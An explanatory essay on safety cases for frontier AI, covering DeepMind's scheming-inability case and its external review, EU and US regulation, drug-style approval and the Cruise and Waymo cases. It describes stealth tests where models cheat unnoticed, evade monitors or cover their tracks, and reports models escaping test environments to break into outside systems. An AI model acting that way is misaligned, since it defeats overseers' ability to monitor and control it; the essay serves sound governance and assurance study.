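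The paper by Phuong and colleagues contains five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes a stealth test in which the model plays a customer support agent who must resolve as many requests as possible under company rules. It can raise its score by cheating, but only if an overseer doesn't notice. In many of the awareness tests, the model has to realise that it can't finish a task unless it changes a configuration file that limits what it can do. Phuong and colleagues found no worrying levels of either ability in any model they tested. They concluded that a model with such results was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, and expected this to hold for its immediate successors over about four months.

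### A published case and an unpublished one

It is unclear whether this safety case persuaded anyone to approve the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, which critics called a breach of its public commitments (Fortune, 2025). The safety case followed in May, although DeepMind may have run the tests earlier. The outside reviewers studied the company's safety framework and the model's documentation but could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to approve the model or meant it as exploratory research.

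Google DeepMind's records are clearer about a different safety case, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body that makes release decisions, reviewed that case before the launch of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. Google DeepMind published only an outline of the safeguards behind it. Outsiders could therefore scrutinise the scheming case, which may not have been used to decide anything, but not the case the council reviewed before the launch.

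### The external review

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise relied on public documents.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. The goal is to be confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Reviewers search each claim, piece of evidence and step of reasoning for defeaters, which are reasons that would undo the argument. In the chemistry tutor example, one defeater is that users might connect the model to more powerful software. The developer must answer each defeater, or estimate the remaining risk and explain why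 it is acceptable. Reviewers can also write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion.

Barrett and colleagues began with the top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This claim covers far more than scheming, and DeepMind's paper never defines severe harm. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell where the model would be used, because DeepMind wrote of "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

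The reviewers' most important objection was to the claim that a schemer needs both abilities. On stealth, they pointed to accidents that ordinary oversight had failed to prevent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes. If oversight can miss an honest mistake, it might also miss a deliberate act that nobody tried to hide. But Knight Capital lost about $460 million, less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and DeepMind could reply that even the CrowdStrike failure was not the kind of disaster it had in mind. This disagreement can't be settled without a definition of severe harm.

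On situational awareness, the reviewers argued that people might give the model whatever it needed. In one of their scenarios, a safety researcher runs a test with a privileged account and unrestricted internet access, and the model uses these to reach real systems. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed three months later also began with a misconfigured test. The models had false information about their surroundings, so they evidently did not need accurate awareness to break in. Those incidents were far less serious than the harms in DeepMind's case and need not have involved scheming, but the case's broadly worded top claim would rule out sufficiently severe harm of the same kind.

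Barrett and colleagues then asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at these tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests mostly check whether the model thinks of changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They gave real weight to only two of the five stealth tests. One asks the model to cover up what it has done, and the other asks it to slip forbidden content past an automatic monitor. In a third stealth test, models swayed people's decisions undetected between 35% and 56% of the time, which casts doubt on human oversight.

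The tests also examined only the language model, which is one of eleven components in the reviewers' plan of a typical deployment. The others include memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors. A model that can't remember earlier sessions may seem unaware in a single session, but become better informed once engineers give it a memory.

None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Barrett and colleagues rejected the argument but took no position on whether its conclusion was true, whereas METR, in its grades for Anthropic, also recorded whether it believed each conclusion.

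### Advice for reviewers

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe, because the developer will already have looked hard for reasons to think it safe. Each reviewer should read the case alone before the group discusses it. Reviewers should also work out how the system could cause harm, and how serious that harm could be, before reading the developer's analysis. Otherwise they are likely to overlook the same things as the developer.

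The team, especially its more experienced members, noticed many of the problems on first reading. With closer contact, they might have returned the case to DeepMind early and asked for the missing documents instead of spending weeks reconstructing them. Formally weighing the evidence made them think carefully, but they found the results of little direct use.

They ask developers to state which decision a case supports, how long the case lasts and what would invalidate it. A developer that withholds evidence should say that the evidence exists and explain its role in the argument. Reviewers should also look for signs that a safety case has helped the people in charge understand the risks.

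### How quickly the evidence aged

How long a case lasts soon became a practical question. In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think had passed three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. The company had left out the fifth stealth test because earlier models could already pass it. Deep Think also approached human performance on the test of covering its tracks, one of the two stealth tests that Barrett and colleagues later found most informative.

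Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card from February, records success rates of almost 100% on three awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. The model's results on the other tests were uneven, and it stayed below the company's alert threshold, which serves as an early warning. A safety case that depends on a model failing such tests needs frequent renewal, particularly when the developer is trying to improve many of the skills that scheming requires. Developers have reason to improve a model's planning and its understanding of its surroundings because both also make it a better assistant.

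Google DeepMind has since added other protections for Gemini 4 Argon, released in 2026. The company monitors the model's written reasoning and actions, and stops the model when necessary. Clymer and colleagues had predicted such a move from arguments about inability to arguments about control.

### The charge that AI researchers borrowed only the name

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, criticised the whole literature on safety cases for frontier AI a month before Barrett and colleagues criticised one document. They did not discuss DeepMind's case, but they accused AI researchers in general of taking the name and basic idea of a safety case while leaving out most of the practice behind it.

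Safety engineers start by describing the system and listing its hazards, the possible sources of harm. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the risk from the rest, and record who accepted the remaining risk. The safety case explains and justifies that work. AI researchers tend to start with a threshold for catastrophe, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known fault, such as a badly specified goal, then becomes a hazard only when the expected damage passes the threshold, and who decides.

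Starting late, which Feakins and colleagues object to, also limits the evidence mostly to tests of a finished model. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not only because it did not crash during tests. An AI developer could remove information about weapons from the training data or, before building a new type of model, consider whether anyone will be able to read its reasoning. A safety case should record such decisions, and the developer should keep updating it until the system goes out of use.

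Their complaint that AI researchers leave out the argument linking evidence to claim does apply to DeepMind, as Barrett and colleagues found. For example, DeepMind claims that its tests reflect the stealth a real schemer would need, and cites the tests themselves as evidence without explicitly arguing why they support that claim.

Feakins and colleagues offer a sample argument that covers weapons and deceptive models and lists precautions before, during and after release. Its evidence comes from published research and it does not concern any particular model, so it illustrates the method without showing that a developer could carry it out for a real frontier system.

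### New hazards and old methods

AI researchers can reply that the hazards are new and that the established methods assume people understand how a system works. Buhl and colleagues make this point briefly, writing that frontier AI systems present "unique assurance challenges that warrant novel analysis". Nobody can divide a trained neural network into parts that, like valves and pumps, have known failure rates. Developers also can't assume that a model that might be scheming will behave the same way whether or not it is being inspected, as they can with a valve.

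The assurance engineers concede a good deal of this. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods, including mathematical proofs that software behaves correctly, to be hard to apply to frontier AI. They also see a problem with the usual calculation of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The severity of human extinction seems infinite, so even a negligible probability produces an infinite risk. They suggest falling back on the British requirement to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Barrett and colleagues note that developers of the most dangerous conventional systems typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish this by testing a system only from the outside. By that standard, no developer could justify a frontier model with behavioural tests alone. The problem is therefore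 not peculiar to DeepMind's paper, though it may be a good reason not to use such models where they could do severe harm.

However, the reply does not excuse the other gaps. DeepMind did not need to understand Gemini's internal workings to define severe harm, say which employees would use the model, describe who would check its work, or give measurable conditions under which the case would expire.

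Feakins and colleagues also point out that the reply undermines the main reason AI researchers gave for recommending safety cases, which was that other industries had used them. If none of the methods from those industries work for AI, the industries' record is no reason to expect AI safety cases to work. Researchers could still defend structured arguments as a way to expose weak reasoning.

### Whether writing a safety case harms a developer's thinking

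Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers should concentrate on safety cases. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case would have bad "epistemic effects", because researchers would have to argue that a model is safe. He expects companies to carry on even without a good case, so the people writing it will be under pressure to make the company look as good as possible. He would prefer a report that collects the strongest evidence for and against serious risk, with outside experts to check it.

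Greenblatt considers the objection that this asks too little of developers. Evidence about AI risk is sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. Sparse evidence is a reason to stop if the developer has to prove safety, but a reason to go ahead if critics have to prove danger. He agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers. But he expects that an emphasis on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their faults would not be enough to make anyone act. He would let developers include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise it.

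Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing badly done safety cases. In their field, a safety case should gather evidence about risks throughout development, which is close to what he wants from a risk report. They see his complaint as a version of their own warning about "paper safety", in which documents satisfy a procedure without making anything safer.

This answer compares Greenblatt's prediction of how companies will behave with an account of how they should behave. The Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with long experience of the method, and it still missed obvious risks. But Greenblatt accepts that changing the document's name doesn't remove the pressure either. Anthropic's February 2026 document was a risk report, yet the company followed up only the survey answers that suggested its model was more capable. Anyone who depends on a favourable conclusion has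 a motive to question unfavourable evidence harder. Barrett and colleagues propose having someone else try to break the argument, which would help with both safety cases and risk reports.

### One document and two expert communities

Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind had already raised about half of the defeaters on Barrett and colleagues' list. They had acknowledged, for instance, that a model might fail tests on purpose, that it could act faster than people can check, and that they had compared its scores with those of very few humans. They considered these problems important but still expected the case to hold in the near future.

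Researchers value a frank list of limitations in a paper, partly because it gives others something to work on, but assurance engineers consider a safety case unfinished if it leaves a defeater unanswered. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to estimate how much risk each unanswered defeater left and explain why that risk was acceptable. Researchers also put their names on a paper to take credit for it, whereas the reviewers wanted the company to be the author of any safety case that supports a release, because the company is responsible for the decision.

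Agreement among "peers" can therefore mean different things. Feakins and colleagues list thirteen documents on safety cases for frontier AI, including two companies' safety policies, and report that none had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves quickly. Approval in such a field may be evidence that other AI researchers find a paper useful, but not that an engineer would let anyone rely on it.

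The right standard for judging a safety case depends on its purpose. Barrett and colleagues applied the standard for deciding whether to use a system, and acknowledged that research calls for a different one. Many of the gaps they found are forgivable if DeepMind meant its case as a worked example for other researchers, but not if it meant to justify using Gemini throughout Google. The reviewers' first recommendation is to find out which decision a safety case is supposed to support.

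## What European and American regulators can accept or refuse

The company that builds a frontier AI model still decides whether to release it. In the European Union, the developer must explain to a regulator why it considers the model's risks acceptable, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. California makes large developers publish a safety policy and follow it, and New York will do much the same from January 2027. None of these laws requires an official to accept a safety case before release, as HSE had to for oil platforms. But European officials can intervene after release, and in an extreme case could order a model off the market.

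### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. It states the duties only in general terms, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that sets out one way to fulfil them.

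The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed and must show compliance by other means. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for staff at AI companies, that non-signatories may face more requests for information. Even for signatories, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's objectives as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Commission has therefore endorsed a procedure for making safety arguments without committing itself to accept any particular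 argument.

The procedure begins with a framework, a general policy on how the developer will assess and reduce risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* says the framework must define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and outline precautions for each. The developer must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, then give an unredacted copy within five working days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

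The developer then assesses the particular model and must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. For each risk, the developer describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. A word such as "moderate" can be enough in place of a numerical estimate.

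Next the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has chosen and justified itself. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for later improvements in the model. Suppose the company with the chemistry tutor places a model in its dangerous tier once it completes 40 of the 200 practice tasks. A model that completes 35 is below the threshold, but the company would have to consider whether better prompting could raise that to 40. If the developer can't show that a risk is acceptable, it must hold the model back, restrict it or add precautions, and then repeat the assessment.

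The Code does not fix how much risk is acceptable, and the developer has to persuade only itself.

### A report due on launch day

The developer records its reasoning in a model report, which is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. In it, the developer must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to go ahead. Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's scheming case lacked much of this. The developer must also hand over all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can judge what a score means.

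The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer that acts in good faith and promptly sends an interim version with its main justification can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

Because of this timing, a developer can release a model even if the AI Office never reads its report, whereas an unread safety case amounted to a refusal for an oil platform. The AI Office's silence is therefore not evidence that anyone there found the argument convincing.

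The Code partly makes up for this by requiring independent evaluators to test the model as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the developer has shown that the model is about as safe as one already proven safe, or it could not find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The developer must justify either exception in the model report. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. Kodama and Chen add that the Code recommends at least 20 working days for testing. But "adequate" can be interpreted in many ways, and the developer chooses the evaluator.

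After release, the developer must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model. It may not retaliate against those who follow the rules on responsible testing, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. METR had weaker protection when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, because its agreement let the company veto publication.

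### What the AI Office can do and has done

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It still prefers to start with informal talks and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes those powers as a series of increasingly forceful steps.

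| Part of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Require documents and information | Requests to many developers since August, including two each to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so, with access that can include source code | None |
| Article 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
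| Article 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Article 93 comes closest to official acceptance. If a developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Even then, the Commission would be accepting a promise about one risk, and only after officials had become worried about it.

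The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Such questions are routine for a new supervisor and do not imply that the AI Office had found anything wrong.

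Later questions were about specific failures. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as warning on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

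KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission had received both companies' replies by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the answers. It has announced no finding against either company.

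A formal case would test how much a safety argument has to cover. The AI Act exempts some research done before a product reaches the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. But developers of the most advanced models must also assess risks that arise during development. If the Commission treats the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment, as Bloomberg's sources suggest it might, a developer's argument would have to cover the development period as well as customers' use of the finished model. Opening a case would also be politically risky, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

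Legal powers are of limited use without staff who can judge developers' answers. Christoph considers the unit that oversees the most advanced models small for its task, and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until it can do so routinely, its officials will depend heavily on evidence that developers choose and produce.

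### California, New York and Washington

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations, or have started to. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and work with outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment.

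No Californian official judges whether the framework is good enough to make a model safe, but once a company has published it, the law requires the company to follow it. Kodama and Chen give the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, whereas the European maximum is at least 3%. Punishing broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise little, or to word their promises so vaguely that nobody can tell when they have broken one.

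California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of information that the public might not otherwise see. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, but not deception during a test designed to provoke it, so developers need not report every worrying test result as an incident.

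New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, except that it requires a more detailed framework and gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Like SB 53, it requires developers to disclose their plans but does not let the state veto each release.

The federal government has relied more on cooperation. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of certain powerful models to report safety test results to the government, but did not make release depend on official approval. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, a government research body, had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and made it the industry's main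 contact for voluntary testing. Under such agreements, government testers can warn a developer about a dangerous ability they find, but they can't block a release, and early access doesn't mean the government has approved the model.

### How developers' frameworks compare

Both the European Code and SB 53 rely on the developer's framework, so its quality matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from established risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores is published with a quotation, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement, so readers can see where they disagree.

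Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, while the median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%. Companies could therefore make much of the improvement by copying what competitors have already promised, without any new science. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

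All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, which makes it hard for a regulator to show that a company has exceeded its own limit. Stelling and colleagues also found phrases such as "may consider" attached to important decisions, including whether to pause development. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later revisions without clearly explaining why. If a company doesn't publish a record of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

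The scores measure what companies wrote, not how safely they behave. A company could score poorly because it described excellent tests badly, or score well for a promise it ignores. The scores also depend on the reviewers' judgement and on an earlier proposal for managing AI risk, whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the comparison. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. Their results still give reason to doubt that either law can hold companies to much, because enforcing a company's framework can't make it more precise than the company wrote it.

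### The case for drug-style approval

Some people want regulators to be able to veto AI deployments. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed regulating large-scale AI deployment the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has explained the FDA's power partly by its reputation, examined the idea in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024). He and Carson Ezell developed the analysis later that year in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024).

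Under the FDA's method, which has been called approval regulation, the regulator requires a company to carry out tests and then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Both parts are necessary. Biden's order doesn't qualify because it required companies to report tests but gave officials no veto. Many ordinary licences don't qualify either, because officials can refuse them but don't require experiments. European law on frontier models requires tests and allows officials to remove a model later, but it isn't approval regulation because companies can sell the model before officials decide.

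The combination changes how companies behave. The regulator usually sets a higher bar than a company would set for itself, so the company has a reason to test more. The company also expects to bring later products to the same regulator, and a reputation for honest testing may get them approved faster. These incentives are weaker for a developer that only has to submit a report on launch day, although it too will have to deal with the AI Office again.

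Carpenter and Ezell then explain what makes the method workable for medicines. The regulator can identify the product and the company behind it. It knows about trials because a company must register a drug before testing it on people, and it would usually notice if someone sold an unapproved drug. Doctors, hospitals and insurers help to enforce the rules. Regulators also know most of the harms to look for and have statistical methods for measuring them.

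Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and a training run uses so much computing power that the owners of data centres may notice it. But regulators may not know which tests a developer has run, or whether it has reported the bad results. Even the FDA struggles to make companies keep their promises after it approves a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs it approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further research.

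A veto at the point of sale would also come too late for some dangers. A failed drug left on a shelf hurts no one, but a thief could copy an unreleased AI model and use it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, which a rule covering only release would not have prevented. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run, when there is no model to test yet.

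### Products that change and harms that nobody can count

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but an AI developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or let it work for longer on each problem. Customers can make some of these changes too, and every change may affect what the model can do. Requiring fresh approval for each one would soon leave the regulator with an enormous backlog, but if none needed approval, the model in use could become very different from the approved one. Google DeepMind expected its safety case on scheming to hold for about four months of new models, so a six-month review would have finished after that period ended.

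It is also hard to define in law which models need approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticise SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for relying on the amount of computing power used in training. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that does extra reasoning before it answers, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that build frontier AI, and examine everything those companies do instead of one model at a time. SB 53 partly takes this approach by tying its strictest duties to a company's revenue, though it still uses computing power to decide which developers it covers. Under company-level regulation, officials don't have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one, but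 to approve a release they would still need to know what the model could do.

The lack of agreed endpoints is a harder problem. An endpoint is the outcome that a trial measures, such as death or liver damage. Researchers can give a drug to thousands of patients and count how many suffer liver damage, but no one can run a trial that counts AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell think the most important obstacle to approval may be that AI tests don't fit a system built on the large samples and well-defined risks of drug trials.

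A regulator may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting to learn whether patients live longer. Tests of dangerous abilities in AI also measure a substitute, as when harmless practice tasks stand in for the steps in making a nerve agent. Researchers can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank did live longer, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes with which to check whether a score of 6 out of 200 means that a model is safe. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

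Testers can also miss dangers they have not imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to provoke bad behaviour in AI models with the stress tests that regulators used before the 2008 financial crisis. Those stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. If regulators approve an AI model based on this kind of testing, the public could have more confidence in it than the evidence justifies.

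Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from the market. The general requirement for review before sale came only in the 1930s, and regulators and scientists developed better tests in the meantime. The EU's present powers over AI models resemble that early stage in one respect, since officials can act against a product already on sale but don't have to approve it first. Model reports, incident reports and the Commission's own tests could gradually provide the knowledge an approval system would need.

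Drug regulators took decades to learn this way, and their learning depended on failures that society could survive. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks may leave no chance to recover and learn, which is an argument for stricter rules from the start. Regulators who want to veto a system before it causes a catastrophe would have to do so before they had agreed on how to measure the risk.

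## Driverless cars in California

California requires companies to get a regulator's permission before they run driverless cars on public roads, whereas no state requires advance permission for frontier AI. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing driverless cars on public roads and another for deploying them. The California Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether they may carry paying passengers. KQED reports that in August 2023 the commission authorised two companies to run driverless cars in San Francisco: Cruise, then owned by General Motors (GM), and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. By the end of October the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Waymo has kept its permits and expanded.

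### The collision and the briefings

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over while she was still underneath. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) records that the car travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour.

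The most detailed account of the next day comes from an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with the utilities commission. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that more than 100 employees, including some who gave the briefings, knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let the "video speak for itself", assuming that officials would then ask about the dragging.

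| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them on 3 October |
|---|---|
| DMV and California Highway Patrol | A video that, according to the DMV, ended when the car first stopped. Nobody mentioned the dragging. |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | Cruise played or tried to play the full video without mentioning the dragging, and sent a copy within hours. |
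| Public Utilities Commission | No video. Cruise employees say that the commission declined an offer to see it. |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video and, according to Cruise employees, a full discussion of the dragging. |
| Journalists | A video that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. |

Cruise and the DMV disagree about which video the DMV saw. Many Cruise participants remembered playing the full version in their briefings, and the lawyers concluded that the company had at least tried to play it. They also found that internet problems had probably disrupted the video in three of the day's meetings. A forensic search did not show which version Cruise played for the DMV. But Cruise conceded that its staff had not told the DMV about the dragging. The DMV heard about it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

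According to the lawyers, Cruise's leaders left out what their car did after the first collision because they were fixated on correcting press reports that blamed the car for that collision. The leaders told everyone, truthfully, that a human driver had caused it. A safety case can mislead in the same way if the developer puts a bad test result in an appendix but leaves it out of the argument.

### Why the DMV suspended Cruise

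The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on 24 October on two grounds, either of which would have been enough. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation, because the attempt to pull over suggested that they might be unable to respond properly when a pedestrian was involved, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds two further grounds for suspending the driverless testing permit. In its order on that permit, the DMV treated the omission as a danger in itself because it hindered officials from evaluating the cars in time. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

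Nobody can calculate how much each ground contributed. The DMV had the full video for eleven days before it acted, which suggests that officials did not see the dragging alone as an emergency, though they may have needed the time to investigate. The safety ground had substance, since Cruise later recalled its software to change how the cars behaved after a collision. The DMV had also acted on bad driving before. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, reports that in 2021 a test vehicle from another company, Pony.ai, hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The DMV quickly took away the company's permit, with no suggestion that it had hidden anything.

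The law firm put more weight on Cruise's conduct. It called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound" by certain senior leaders and employees, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. But Cruise had asked for an investigation of disclosure, not the safety of the cars, so the firm was more likely to find a failure of disclosure. The firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) points out that GM was also the firm's client, and that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's.

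The lawyers found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

A regulator that gets most of its evidence from a company has good reason to treat concealment as a safety problem. Before the collision, a DMV official might have assumed that a favourable test report from Cruise was complete. Once the official knows that the company leaves out bad news, that report and everything else in the file become weaker evidence. A single omission can therefore undermine a safety case even if every statement in it is true.

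### Waymo's safety case and its crash record

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is that its cars pose no "unreasonable risk". Waymo says it breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and tests every new version of its software and hardware against them before release. The tests cover the vehicle, its driving and how the company runs the fleet. In the safety case, Waymo sets out the evidence and examines whether this process is adequate. Waymo has published the approach but not the full case with all its evidence.

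Some of the evidence comes from simulations in which Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

After release, Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. The comparison is based on papers that Waymo researchers and colleagues published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. One paper covers 56.7 million miles. Its main results, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo has since applied the method to 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, more than half of them in California.

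| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These figures include crashes that were another driver's fault. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. The reduction is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions that caused injuries, at 48%.

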